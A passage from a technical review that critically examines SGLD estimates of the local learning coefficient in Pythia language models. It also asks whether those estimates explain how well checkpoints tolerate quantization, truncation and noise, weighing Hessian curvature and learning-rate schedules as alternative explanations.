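They then studied the model's 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) separately at 154 checkpoints, on a task of completing nested brackets. Using small random displacements that left the predictions nearly intact, they split the rise in loss into a quadratic part, which the curvature trace determines, and a quartic part, the first correction to it. Across checkpoints, a component's SGLD estimate tracked its quartic coefficient, with a partial rank correlation of 0.50 after controlling for the trace and other trends.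 The corresponding correlation for the trace was −0.07. These results cover only single components of one model on one artificial task, but they are a reason not to treat "trace divided by 20" as the value the sampler returns. That formula describes the loss close to the minimum, and the sampler may spend most of its time where the loss is well above it.

Ji and colleagues also evaluated the quadratic formula at many settings, using the measured curvatures of each component. The estimate kept growing, roughly as the 0.6th power of nβ/γ over a hundredfold range. They found no clear gap between large and near-zero curvatures. With such a gap, the estimate would have leveled off as nβ/γ grew, and that level would have been a natural value to report. Without one, the estimate depends on the choice of β and γ, and no setting stands out as the right one.

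### Tests against known coefficients

Researchers can check the estimates on deep linear networks, because mathematicians have worked out λ for them. Such a network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with nothing nonlinear in between. Many sequences of matrices have the same product, so the network's best weights form a singular set. Lau and colleagues compared estimates at random weights in this set with the smallest λ anywhere in it, which is only a lower bound on λ at those weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed weights whose coefficient they knew exactly.

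Their benchmark covers networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights at the most degenerate solutions, and networks with up to about 10,000 weights at less degenerate ones. They tested five samplers over a range of step sizes on 100 problems. They ran each sampler for 50,000 steps and used only the last 5,000, with a million data points, β = 1/log n and γ = 1.

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but many plain SGLD runs at those step sizes broke down numerically. The RMSProp variant and a similar one based on the Adam optimizer were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. The RMSProp variant's failures are also easier to notice, because it returns absurd values or none at all when the step size is too large, while plain SGLD can return a wrong value that looks plausible. The remaining errors depended on how degenerate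 the solution was. Plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions, and the two adaptive samplers consistently overestimated it at the less degenerate ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates.

These results show that SGLD can recover λ in large networks, but they don't apply directly to Pythia. In the benchmark, nβ is about 72,000 and γ is 1, so under the quadratic formula a direction contributes half its full value when its curvature is 0.000014. For Pythia that threshold is 10, about 700,000 times higher. The benchmark runs were also 250 to 500 times longer than the Pythia runs. In the comparison between the two kinds of solution, Hitchcock and Hoogland chose the step size that gave the most accurate estimates, which requires knowing the true values. They also note that deep linear networks lack some forms of degeneracy that other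 models can have.

A second test uses very small networks in which the degeneracy is stronger. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes λ exactly for two-parameter models whose excess loss behaves like a polynomial. The paper applies the algorithm to networks that reuse the same small weight matrix in every layer and raise each intermediate value to a fixed power. At the point where both parameters are zero, the paper compares the exact values with SGLD estimates from five chains of 10,000 steps. The table gives the results for networks that square their intermediate values.

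| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every estimate was too low, including those for third and fourth powers. The pull towards w* lowers estimates for very flat functions, as in the w1⁴ example, but poorly tuned chains could also lower them. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings throughout, and better tuning might shrink the errors.

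The estimates in the table are at least in the right order, but estimates for networks with different powers sometimes are not. With two layers, the network that uses third powers has a larger coefficient than the one that uses fourth powers (0.188 against 0.150) but a smaller estimate (0.081 against 0.093). *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) recommends running SGLD on another case where the exact coefficients are known.

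Sampler settings that work for one network may not work for another. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network after calibrating the sampler. With the settings held fixed, the estimate for a network with a different activation function was 157 ± 57, and the chains were inconsistent with one another. The estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, which is impossible for a learning coefficient. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists the settings needed to keep SGLD numerically stable in five experiments, and the step sizes differ by a factor of 300.

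### Noise, slope and step size

Even when the chain samples well, the estimate can be wrong, because nβ multiplies the difference E[L(w)] − L(w*) and so magnifies any error in the reference loss L(w*). Cai demonstrates this on K = w1² with nβ = 10,000 and slight random noise in each loss measurement. The estimate was 0.53 with the exact reference loss, but 11 with the lowest noisy loss along the chain as the reference, because the lowest of many noisy measurements falls below the true loss, here by about 0.001. At nβ = 30, an error of 0.001 would shift the estimate by only 0.03. The Pythia settings are thus much less sensitive to this kind of noise, although they resolve far less of the geometry.

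The 0.53 is slightly above the true value of 0.5 because the steps have a finite size. Cai calculates a bias for this function of 5% at the step size used and 11% at twice that size.

A different problem is that trained weights are rarely an exact minimum. If the loss still slopes at w*, the chain can slide downhill and find lower losses than the reference. For a purely linear loss with gradient g, Cai's calculation gives

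λ̂ = −(nβ)² ‖g‖² / γ.

With the Pythia settings, a gradient g changes the estimate by −3‖g‖², so a gradient of length 1 would lower it by 3 and one of length 10 by 300. In small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Cai obtained an average estimate of −3161 after the first pass through the data. At a checkpoint like that, the estimate reflects the slope and gives almost no information about the volume of good weights.

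### Whether the chains converge

Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume some form of the condition that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the standard assumptions fail for these networks whenever N is greater than 1. They also cite a theorem that a chain with a fixed step size diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. SGLD still works locally in their benchmark, and they describe explaining this success as an open theoretical problem.

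*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds in theory that, for small step sizes, the chain drifts along a connected set of minima towards the more singular parts. If this happens during estimation, λ̂ partly describes a more degenerate solution near w* rather than w* itself.

The Pythia chains may be too short to reach equilibrium. Under the plain SGLD update, the variance of a weight in a flat direction approaches its final value 1/γ at a rate of about ηγ per step. After 100 steps, the variance reaches only 9% of that value for the model with 6.9 billion weights, 59% for the model with one billion, and practically 100% for the smallest. Preconditioning lengthens many of the steps by a factor of up to 1/a, but even steps ten times longer would bring the variance for the largest model to only 59%. For models of this size, λ̂ may therefore depend on the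 length of the run as well as on β and γ, and comparing λ̂ between model sizes means little.

### Comparing checkpoints at fixed settings

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on β and may be far from the true coefficients. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, with the same settings, and hypothesize that the error doesn't distort the comparison. λ̂ then only has to put the checkpoints in the right order, which is a much weaker requirement than matching the true coefficients.

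In the deep linear benchmark, the RMSProp and Adam variants ranked the coefficients well at step sizes too small to give accurate values. Lau and colleagues also found that λ̂ changes with training settings such as the learning rate in the way they expected of a complexity measure.

However, using fixed settings doesn't guarantee that the estimates rank checkpoints correctly. Suppose the loss is quadratic, and one checkpoint has 1,000 directions of curvature 100 while another has 50,000 directions of curvature 0.1, with all other directions flat. The true coefficients are 500 and 25,000. At the Pythia settings the estimates are about 455 and 248, so the checkpoint with the smaller coefficient gets the larger estimate. The estimates would rank checkpoints correctly if the curvatures kept roughly the same distribution during training and only the number of curved directions changed, but nobody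 has established this for Pythia.

In Cai's MNIST networks, whether the estimate rises or falls during training depends on which reference loss is subtracted. With the loss at the checkpoint, as in the standard estimator, the average estimate rose from −3161 after the first pass through the data to 253 after 40 passes and 373 after 100. With the lowest loss along the chain, it fell from 235 to 117 and then to 91. The early rise in the first series comes largely from the slope, which matters less in a network that has trained for longer. But the two series also move in opposite directions between passes 40 and 100, when the training loss was already below 0.07.

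## Do checkpoints with lower estimates tolerate more compression?

Within a single Pythia model, checkpoints with lower estimates mostly do tolerate more compression. Urdshals and colleagues compressed checkpoints of nine models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and found that the networks needed finer grids for their weights as λ̂ rose during training. But the size of the effect does not follow the formula that motivated the experiment, and the checkpoints with low estimates are also the early ones.

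All nine models trained on the same text, the Pile, in the same order. The checkpoints run from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of the full 143,000. Urdshals and colleagues dropped the later checkpoints because the original runs looked unstable there. The results therefore leave out more than a third of training, including the late period when rounding can become much more harmful for reasons connected with the learning rate. Before compressing the models, the researchers folded the weights of the normalization layers into the linear layers that follow, which changes the scale of some weights but leaves every output the same.

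### Rounding to a shared grid

The quantization grid is symmetric around zero. For an even number n_q and a clip range r, the spacing is

Δ = r / (n_q/2 − 1),

and the allowed values are the multiples of Δ from −r to r. With n_q = 8 and r = 0.3, the spacing is 0.1 and a weight can take seven values: 0, ±0.1, ±0.2 and ±0.3. A weight of 0.17 becomes 0.2, and a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.3. Urdshals and colleagues count log2 n_q bits per weight, which is three bits here.

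Widening the clip range preserves more of the large weights but spreads the grid values further apart, so Urdshals and colleagues searched for the r that gave the rounded network the lowest loss. They then recorded the critical level n_q*, the smallest n_q at which the loss rises by no more than 0.5 nats per token.

They chose this tolerance because the curves of loss increase against n_q bend at an increase of about 0.5. This is serious damage for a language model, since the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct next tokens falls by 39%.

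For each model, λ̂ increased during training, and n_q* rose with it. The relationship was close to linear over a large part of training. Linear fits accounted for at least 98% of the variation in n_q* among the fitted checkpoints (R² ≥ 0.98).

The fits exclude some checkpoints, which the plots show in a fainter shade. Urdshals and colleagues give no rule for choosing these points and no R² for the complete set, so the 0.98 describes the part of training over which the relation looked linear. For the models with 14 million and 70 million weights, the checkpoint at step 90,000 is missing because the quantization algorithm failed on it. In the 14-million-weight model, λ̂ was also very large at that step, which Urdshals and colleagues attribute to unstable training. A very high estimate alongside a failed quantization would fit the general trend, but a damaged checkpoint could have caused both.

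Urdshals and colleagues also tried a cruder version that skips the search and sets r to the largest absolute weight in the network. The critical level still rose with λ̂, but the straight lines fitted less well. They suggest that the searched version may probe the loss near w* better. Outliers could also explain the poorer fit, because when r is the largest absolute weight, a single outlier sets the spacing for every other weight. If that outlier doubles, n_q* roughly doubles too, even though the network tolerates the same rounding errors as before.

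In a separate experiment on Pythia models, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*) rounded weights in groups, with one scale for each group. At 3 bits per weight (n_q = 8), the increase in loss on mathematics problems grew with group size, while at 4 and 5 bits it stayed near zero. The trained weights, and therefore λ, were the same each time, so the critical level depends on the grid as well as the network. Only the ordering of critical levels across checkpoints under a fixed scheme can test the hypothesis.

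That ordering doesn't depend on setting the tolerance to 0.5. Urdshals and colleagues plotted the critical level at three tolerances, with and without the clip search, and the curves had similar shapes.

### Truncated matrices

Rounding keeps every weight and stores it less precisely. Truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) instead reduces the number of values to store. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each multiplied by a number called a singular value, and drops the terms with the smallest singular values. For a matrix with d1 rows and d2 columns, keeping n terms requires

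d1·n + n + n·d2

numbers. If the matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, that is 2,001n numbers in place of a million, so truncation saves nothing until it has removed more than half of the terms.

Urdshals and colleagues factorized all the matrices in selected layers, leaving out the first and last layers and avoiding neighbouring pairs. They also left the embedding and unembedding matrices, which convert tokens to vectors and back, unfactorized. For each checkpoint, they recorded the critical fraction, which is the fraction of the original parameter count at which the loss had risen by 0.5. A high critical fraction means that the network tolerates little truncation. In the smallest models, the embedding matrices hold most of the parameters, so the critical fraction always stays close to 1 and can hardly vary.

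The critical fraction mostly rose with λ̂, as the hypothesis requires, although Urdshals and colleagues report no linear fit. The exception is the model with 6.9 billion weights, whose critical fraction levelled off late in training while λ̂ kept rising. They point out that the knee in the loss curve for these checkpoints lies at a loss increase of between 1 and 1.5, so a tolerance of 0.5 may measure a different part of the curve. This is plausible, but choosing a new tolerance for the one model that departs from the trend would make the test much easier to pass.

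Plain truncation is a noisy test because the choice of which terms to drop is based on the weights alone and ignores which inputs reach the layer. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, tried to predict the loss of accuracy from the compression ratio and simple statistics of the weights, such as how evenly the singular values are spread. For a variant of SVD that takes the inputs into account, the best formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the measured loss of accuracy on held-out cases. For plain SVD, the correlation was only 0.28. Simple spectral statistics are therefore unlikely to explain the trend with λ̂ by themselves. However, Xu compared different finished models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and these statistics might predict the loss of accuracy better within a single training run.

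### Added noise

Adding noise to the weights measures how precisely a code would have to specify them, although it doesn't compress the network. Urdshals and colleagues added noise in two ways. The absolute version adds normal noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight. The relative version makes the standard deviation proportional to the size of the weight, so at σ = 0.1 it is 0.05 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.001 for a weight of 0.01. The critical σ is the value at which the loss has risen by 0.5, so a more robust network has a higher critical σ.

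With relative noise, the critical σ mostly fell as λ̂ rose, which agrees with the quantization results. There was no such simple trend with absolute noise. Urdshals and colleagues think changes in weight size during training probably affect the absolute-noise result.

If they are right, the size of the weights matters for quantization too. Rounding to a grid with spacing Δ displaces each weight by about Δ/√12, so the critical absolute noise roughly measures the spacing that the network tolerates. The critical level, n_q* = 2r/Δ + 2, also depends on the clip range r. Suppose a network tolerates a spacing of 0.01 throughout training, but its weights grow and the best clip range rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Then n_q* rises from 22 to 42 even though the network is no more sensitive to errors of a given size.

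If the tolerated spacing had shrunk steadily as λ̂ rose, the critical absolute noise should also have fallen steadily, but the result was mixed. This suggests that growth in the weights may explain some of the rise in n_q*. The mixed result also fits poorly with the volume argument. The volume V(ε) is measured in absolute distances in weight space, so the absolute noise test is closer to the definition than the other test.

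### Removed attention heads

The last scheme removes whole attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Urdshals and colleagues chose heads at random, set their weight matrices to zero and retrained the rest of the network for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate. They used the lowest training loss during retraining as the loss of the pruned network. They did not calculate critical values or compare them with λ̂ because the resulting curves were too jagged.

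This procedure would be a poor test of the hypothesis even without the ruggedness. A random choice may select important heads in one checkpoint and heads that matter little in the next. Taking the lowest of many noisy losses understates the damage. Retraining also moves the network away from w*, while λ describes the region around w*. The 1,000 retraining steps extend training by 50% for a checkpoint from step 2,000 but by only about 1% for one from step 90,000. The early checkpoint may improve because of this extra training, which would hide some of the damage.

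Removing individual weights may work better. As Cheng and colleagues deleted more of the smallest weights from Pythia checkpoints, the loss on mathematics and code rose along curves of roughly the same shape, whose scale depended on the model's size, its training tokens and its starting loss. On question answering, the checkpoints shared no common curve, and the loss fell at some pruning levels and rose at others. A checkpoint's tolerance for compression therefore depends partly on the text used to measure the loss. Cheng and colleagues didn't estimate the LLC, so we don't know whether λ̂ would predict the scale of the mathematics and code curves.

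### Were the 2.8-billion-weight checkpoints really different?

For one of the nine models, some checkpoints with different labels contain the same weights, which makes them unusable as separate points in these comparisons. Cheng and colleagues computed cryptographic hashes (file fingerprints) for the 23 Pythia checkpoints they used and found that three checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-weight model, published for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000, load identical weights. They excluded these three and found no duplicates among the checkpoints they compressed from five other sizes. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found the same fault and switched to an intact version of the model.

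Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, identified which files are faulty. Pythia models come in two variants, a standard one and a deduplicated one, which was meant to be trained on a copy of the Pile without duplicate documents. The repository for the standard 2.8-billion-weight model stores each checkpoint in several formats. The single-file formats contain the same weights at every step, and these are nearly identical to the deduplicated model's final weights. In the format that splits the weights across several files, the weights change from step to step, but they are copies of the deduplicated model's checkpoints. The deduplicated model's own files and an earlier release of the standard model are sound.

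The effect on an experiment therefore depends on which files it loaded. With the single-file versions, every checkpoint would have given the same n_q* and, apart from sampling noise, the same λ̂. But Urdshals and colleagues report that λ̂ rises smoothly with the training step in every model larger than 70 million weights, including this one, so their checkpoints almost certainly had different weights.

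They may still have used the deduplicated model's weights under the standard model's name. This would matter little, because the comparison is between checkpoints of a single run, and both sets of files with changing weights come from a real run. Li even finds evidence that the deduplicated 2.8-billion-weight model trained on the standard Pile by mistake. When Li restarted training from that model's first checkpoint, the standard data consistently led to weights closer to the published ones than the deduplicated data did.

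*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports another defective checkpoint, at step 116,000 of the one-billion-weight model, but this is outside the range that Urdshals and colleagues used. Comparisons between models have a separate weakness because the 6.9-billion-weight model started from a different kind of random initialization than the smaller ones, according to *Pythia*, an online guide to the released checkpoints.

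### The formula and the measurements

The volume argument gives b* = (λ/d) log2(1/ε) bits per weight, which makes n_q* exponential in λ. In their introduction, Urdshals and colleagues describe a linear relation between λ̂ and "compressibility measured in bits", which would mean log2 n_q*. But their plots have n_q* itself on the vertical axis, and in their results section they say that n_q* rises linearly with λ̂.

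The high R² doesn't show which relation is correct. The table gives the R² of a straight line fitted to each of two nonlinear curves, assuming evenly spaced checkpoints in λ̂ and no noise. In the first curve, n_q* is exponential in λ̂, as in the formula. In the second, n_q* grows with the square root of λ̂, as happens when rounding errors act on a quadratic loss and only the number of weights that matter changes.

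| Rise in n_q* over the fitted checkpoints | R² if n_q* is exponential in λ̂ | R² if n_q* grows as √λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| 3-fold | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| 4-fold | 0.969 | 0.979 |

If n_q* no more than triples over the fitted range, a straight line reaches an R² of 0.98 under either relation. The fits therefore show that n_q* rises smoothly with λ̂, but they provide little evidence about the form of the relation.

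The size of the effect is a much bigger problem. For the largest model, with λ̂ = 300, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 4 × 10^−8 bits per weight. The coarsest grid in this scheme, with n_q = 4, has three values and takes at least log2 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per weight. Actual networks need more. When Cheng and colleagues rounded smaller Pythia models with a separate scale for each output channel of a layer, the damage was large at 3 bits and small at 4 bits or more.

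Even if the estimates were as high as possible, at d/2, they would give only half a bit per weight at ε = 0.5, which isn't enough to choose between two values.

The formula's answer also depends on the units of loss. A loss increase of 0.5 nats equals 0.72 bits, but using 0.72 instead of 0.5 cuts b* by more than half. The formula gives zero bits for every network at a tolerance of 1, and a negative number of bits above 1. The volume law doesn't have this defect, because changing the units also changes its constant c, which the formula omits.

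The explanation still fails even with the constant restored. If n_q* rises from 8 to 10 between two checkpoints of the largest model, the network takes 2.2 billion more bits, but a rise of 100 in λ accounts for only 100 of those bits at ε = 0.5.

The formula also doesn't match the shape of the loss curves. Solving it for the loss increase at a given grid gives ε = n_q^(−d/λ), and with the values above, d/λ is 23 million. Going from n_q = 8 to n_q = 10 would then shrink the loss increase by a factor with more than two million digits. The predicted curve would be practically vertical, whereas the measured curves bend at a loss increase of about 0.5.

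None of this affects the theorem about two-part codes, but that theorem concerns a different code and doesn't support the quantization results either. The experiments support the looser hypothesis that checkpoints with a higher coefficient tolerate less compression, but only as an observed pattern that the volume argument doesn't explain.

Urdshals and colleagues also use the results as an independent check on λ̂ for models whose true coefficients are unknown. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, because estimates that were mostly sampling noise wouldn't agree with n_q*. However, λ̂ depends on how much the loss rises when the sampler displaces the weights, and n_q* depends on how large a displacement raises the loss by 0.5. Both quantities respond to how sensitive the network is to changes in its weights, so they could agree closely even if neither tracked λ.

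### Later checkpoints are also better ones

A complexity measure is most useful for telling apart networks with the same loss, but the Pythia checkpoints differ in loss. In all but the three smallest models, λ̂ rises smoothly during training, so ordering checkpoints by λ̂ is the same as ordering them by age. The checkpoints with low estimates have had less training and predict text less well.

Urdshals and colleagues also plotted n_q* against the training step, and the curves look much like those against λ̂. They regard this as expected because λ̂ increases with the step. But any quantity that changes steadily during training, such as the number of tokens seen or the loss, could therefore produce a similar plot. The nine models are not nine independent tests of λ̂ against these alternatives, because λ̂ and the training step rise together in most of them.

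Cases in which λ̂ and compressibility don't change together are more informative. When the 6.9-billion-weight model was truncated, for example, λ̂ kept rising across checkpoints but the critical fraction did not. The three smallest models could provide other cases, since their λ̂ changes less regularly. If n_q* followed those irregularities rather than the training step, that would be good evidence for a specific link between n_q* and λ̂. Urdshals and colleagues don't report such an analysis, and their quantization plots omit the checkpoint at which the smallest model had its very large estimate.

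Because the checkpoints differ in loss, the one with the lower n_q* may not give the shorter description at a given level of performance. Suppose that an early checkpoint has a loss of 3.0 nats per token and reaches 3.5 when rounded with n_q = 8, while a later checkpoint of the same model has a loss of 2.5 and reaches 3.0 with n_q = 12. Measured by n_q*, the early checkpoint is more compressible. But the later one has a loss of 3.0 at about 3.6 bits per weight, whereas the early one has that loss only before rounding, at 16 bits per weight.

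## Could curvature, training schedule or choice of coordinates explain the relation?

Because λ̂ rises with the training step in most Pythia models, training time could explain its relation to n_q*. The other compression tests have the same problem. Urdshals and colleagues found that the critical noise level varies with the training step much as it does with λ̂, and that the critical fraction in the SVD experiments mostly rises with both. Each model has one training run, so a regression could separate the effect of λ̂ from that of the training step only through small deviations from their shared trend.

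More training steps can make a network harder to round only by changing some property of the network, and λ is one candidate among several. The loss may curve more steeply around the later weights. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, falls by more than half over the range of checkpoints in the study. The weights also change in size, which matters for any code that rounds them to a shared grid. Some of these changes could affect both λ̂ and n_q*, which would produce a correlation between them even if λ had no influence on rounding.

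### How much rounding raises the loss

For a small displacement u of the weights, the loss rises by approximately

g·u + ½ uᵀHu,

where g is the gradient at w* and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Rounding to a grid with spacing Δ moves each weight by an error between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. Suppose that the errors fall evenly over this interval and are independent of one another. Each then has mean zero and variance Δ²/12. The gradient term averages to zero, and so does every term that multiplies the errors of two different weights. Only the diagonal entries of H remain, and their sum is the Hessian trace, tr H. The expected loss increase is therefore

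½ · (Δ²/12) · tr H = (Δ²/24) · tr H.

Lau and colleagues give the equivalent result for normal noise with standard deviation σ, which raises the loss by about ½σ² tr H.

Setting the increase equal to the tolerance ε gives the widest spacing the network can take. With a clip range of r, the number of intervals is 2r/Δ + 2, so

n_q* ≈ 2 + r √( tr H / (6ε) ).

For r = 0.3, ε = 0.5 and a trace of 6,000, this comes to about 15 intervals, or just under 4 bits per weight. Doubling the clip range or quadrupling the trace raises the number of intervals to about 29.

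The coefficient λ doesn't appear in this formula. A flat direction helps only by adding nothing to the trace, and a single very steep direction can add more to it than thousands of gentle ones combined.

The approximation is most accurate for fine grids. On a coarse grid, many weights are smaller than half the spacing and round to zero, so their errors are the negatives of the weights themselves rather than independent random numbers. Clipping also adds errors to the largest weights. The loss may also stop being quadratic well before it has risen by 0.5 nats.

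### If the estimate follows the trace

When all curvatures are far below 10, the quadratic formula for λ̂ reduces to tr H/20 at the Pythia settings. Putting 20λ̂ in place of the trace, with ε = 0.5, gives

n_q* ≈ 2 + 2.6 r √λ̂.

On this account, λ̂ and n_q* correlate because both measure how steep the loss is. The formula also gives a sensible number of intervals, about 15 for λ̂ = 300 and r = 0.3, whereas the volume argument gives a tiny fraction of a bit per weight. The formula's square root is compatible with a linear fit, since a straight line fits a square-root curve very well over the range that the Pythia fits probably cover.

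The absolute noise experiment is harder to reconcile with this account. Under the same approximations, the critical noise level is √(2ε/tr H), so it should fall in proportion to 1/√λ̂ during training. Urdshals and colleagues found no such simple trend. Either the trace doesn't rise steadily with λ̂ in these models, or the loss is far from quadratic by the time it has increased by 0.5. The component measurements by Ji and colleagues are also evidence against a simple proportionality between λ̂ and the trace, since λ̂ followed the quartic part of the loss instead.

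Measuring the trace of the Hessian H at each Pythia checkpoint would provide much of the evidence needed to decide whether curvature explains the relation. The full Hessian of a billion-weight network has 10^18 entries, but estimating the trace doesn't require computing them all. Hutchinson's estimator draws a vector z whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, computes the product Hz, and averages zᵀHz over several draws. The off-diagonal terms cancel on average, leaving the trace. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses this estimator alongside λ̂ and describes it as requiring little enough computation to repeat many times during training.

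After measuring the trace, researchers could check whether λ̂ predicts any of the variation in n_q* that r√(tr H) does not explain. They could also vary the tolerance and the localization strength γ. If the trace explains the relation, cutting the tolerance to a quarter of its value should double n_q* − 2. Doubling γ should roughly halve λ̂ at every checkpoint if the estimate is proportional to the trace, but should barely change it if most of the estimate comes from very steep directions.

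*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares the Hessian trace with λ̂ over the training of a language model and finds that they reveal related information about its development, with λ̂ giving the clearer picture. The paper notes that the trace comes from second derivatives at one point, while λ̂ comes from gradients at many nearby points, so the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Their agreement suggests that both reflect something real about the loss, but it doesn't show which of them determines how much damage rounding does.

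### What happens when the learning rate falls

Experiments that did not measure the LLC show that the learning rate affects quantization error more than the length of training does. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, used GPTQ to compress hundreds of checkpoints from six open families of language models to 3 and 4 bits. They measured quantization error as the relative increase in cross-entropy.

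SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, is the most instructive case because its learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens before it decayed. The quantization error rose quickly at the start of training, stayed nearly level while the rate was constant, and jumped when the rate began to fall. In the OLMo2 models, the learning rate followed a slow cosine curve and then a short, steep decline. Their error grew gradually during the cosine phase and sharply during the decline.

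These models differ in many ways, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own. They trained the 160-million-weight Pythia architecture at a constant learning rate on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web text. At 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens, they branched off a copy and lowered its learning rate to zero. The copies ended with similar quantization errors, even though the last was trained on almost seven times as many tokens as the first. The error rose slightly at the constant rate, but much less than it did while the rate was being lowered. Two other quantization methods showed similar trends.

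Earlier studies concluded that networks become harder to quantize as they are trained on more data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced that pattern with a cosine schedule. When they used a constant learning rate followed by a decay, the quantization error grew more slowly with the number of training tokens in a 70-million-weight model and didn't grow at all in a 160-million-weight one.

Other training choices also affected the error from rounding. Of two runs with similar validation loss, the one with a peak learning rate of 0.003 had a smaller increase in loss after rounding than the one with 0.001. Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, also reduced the error, but by less. Averaging the weights of the last five checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate gave a worse full-precision model than lowering the rate, but after rounding to 3 bits, the averaged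 model had a lower loss than any of the models whose learning rate had been lowered.

The Hessian trace was consistent with the rounding formula. In the 160-million-weight runs, it was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly whenever the rate decayed, much like the quantization error. Runs with larger peak learning rates had smaller traces. Plots of the loss between the original and rounded weights show that rounding moved the weights further at larger learning rates, but the loss surface was flat enough that the loss still increased less.

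*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives figures for a different model, OPT-125M.

| Last phase of training | Hessian trace | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 1,605 | 35.6 |
| Decaying learning rate | 1,859 | 31.3 to 31.4 |
| Weight averaging | 1,385 | 31.8 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss in nats, so lower is better. By the rounding formula, the increase in loss from a given grid should be 34% larger for the decayed model than for the averaged one, although the two predict text almost equally well. Their n_q* values would differ by only about 16%, because n_q* depends on the square root of the trace.

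Weight size is less promising as a general explanation. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared two optimizers that led to different overall weight norms and different gradient norms late in training, and the quantization errors were almost identical. However, they ran GPTQ with a separate scale for each group of 128 weights. Uneven weight growth could still matter on the single grid that Urdshals and colleagues used for the whole network.

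Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did not estimate the LLC, but their 160-million-weight runs would make a good test because they separate token count from learning rate. If λ̂ tracks compressibility regardless of the schedule, it should stay nearly level while the learning rate is constant, jump in each decayed copy, and end at a similar value whether the copy was trained on 12 or 82 billion tokens. If λ̂ kept rising with token count while the learning rate was constant, much of the Pythia correlation would be due to Pythia's learning rate falling throughout training.

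### The late collapse in Pythia-160M

Pythia shows a much larger change than the one in the LLC study, but most of it comes later in training. In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) rounded all 154 public checkpoints of the 160-million-weight model to 4 bits, with a separate scale for each group of 128 weights within a row, and to 8 bits, with one scale per row. Unlike GPTQ, this method uses no data to correct the rounding errors. The table converts Armstrong's perplexity gaps to loss increases in nats, where a gap of G corresponds to an increase of ln(1 + G).

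| Step | Learning rate (% of maximum) | Full-precision perplexity | 4-bit perplexity gap | 4-bit loss increase | 8-bit loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99 | 40.1 | 6.8% | 0.066 | 0.0004 |
| 70,000 | 57 | 33.7 | 11.4% | 0.108 | 0.0011 |
| 83,000 | 44 | 34.4 | 19.1% | 0.175 | 0.0011 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.385 | 0.0020 |
| 120,000 | 16 | 34.9 | 158.4% | 0.949 | 0.0056 |
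| 143,000 | 10 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 1.820 | 0.0079 |

Urdshals and colleagues stopped at step 90,000, when the learning rate was about 38% of its maximum, so their range covers the slow rise and only the beginning of the collapse. Their tolerance of 0.5 nats corresponds to a perplexity gap of 65%, which Armstrong's 4-bit grid first exceeds between steps 100,000 and 120,000. Armstrong didn't estimate the LLC, so it is unknown whether λ̂ also rises sharply after step 90,000. The later checkpoints are public and could be used to test the relation outside the range in which it was found. If λ̂ kept rising at its earlier pace while the damage from rounding multiplied, the linear relation would not hold there.

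Armstrong dates the onset to step 77,000, when full-precision perplexity stopped improving and the learning rate was still at half its maximum. On this reading, the cause is continued training after convergence, rather than the decay of the learning rate. A single run can't separate the two, because the rate was falling throughout. SmolLM3 is evidence against Armstrong's reading, because its quantization error stayed level during the long constant-learning-rate phase even though its validation loss also changed little.

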